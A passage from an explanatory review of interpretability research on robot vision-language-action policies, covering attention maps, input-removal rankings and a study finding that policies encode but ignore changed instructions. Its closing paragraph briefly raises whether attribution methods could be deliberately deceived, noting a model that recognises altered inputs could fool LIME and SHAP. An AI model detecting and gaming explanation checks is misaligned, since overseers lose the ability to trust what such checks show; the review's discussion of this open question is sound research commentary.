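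Their maps also highlighted corners of the image that were irrelevant to the task. The researchers suggest that the network uses these patches to store information about the whole scene. If so, a bright patch may show where the network stores information that came from elsewhere in the image.

Like the four-legged robot recovering from a fall, these policies rely on different inputs at different times. In 25 of 30 LIBERO tasks, *IMPACT-VLA* found that the kind of input that contributed most to success changed between phases of the run. Removing its top-ranked inputs reduced success more than removing the inputs that most changed the next action (0.81 against 0.67 on the study's measure of lost success). But a ranking made by simply removing one input at a time scored 0.78, which isn't clearly different from 0.81. The study's rankings were fairly stable across four ways of replacing an input,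 with rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.82.

Attention can also seem to follow the instruction. *VLA-Trace* (2026) reports that when a robot has to turn on a stove and put a pot on it, attention moves from the stove to the pot at the right time. This shift would also happen if the robot had learned what to do in this kitchen and ignored the instruction.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested that possibility with four robot policies. They kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object, which the robot could see and reach. In simulation, the robots still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. Real robots running two of the policies did the same in 80.8% and 94.2% of trials.

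The policies did process the instruction. Replacing it with an unrelated sentence reduced one policy's success on the original task from 98% to 65%. In the two policies that Jiang and colleagues examined internally, a linear classifier could identify the newly named object almost perfectly from the network's activity. In one of these two, the instruction accounted for more than a quarter of the measured attention contribution to actions on the LIBERO tasks, but only about 2% on another set of simulated tasks.

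Without the behavioural test, someone could easily conclude from these results that the robot fetches whatever it is asked for. Robot training data often pair each scene with one task, so the scene alone can be enough to identify the object, just as the opponent's paddle was enough to locate the ball in Pong. Jiang and colleagues' internal measurements suggest explanations for the failure but, as they point out, don't establish its cause.

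### Limits that remain untested

Several other limits probably apply to language models too, but these experiments don't test them. One is the impossibility theorem for complete and linear attributions. Jiang and colleagues' result is consistent with the theorem's implication that a score may not predict the response to a changed input, but their attention measure isn't the kind of attribution the theorem covers. Removing a passage of text directly shows what the model would do without it, but not what the model would do if the passage's content were different.

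Researchers also don't know how much these scores would change if a developer trained the same large language model again. Training dozens of copies to find out, as researchers did with small networks, would be extremely expensive. Another open question is whether someone could deliberately deceive these methods. The trick that fooled LIME and SHAP works only if the model can recognise altered inputs, and a language model could probably tell when sentences were missing from a conversation.
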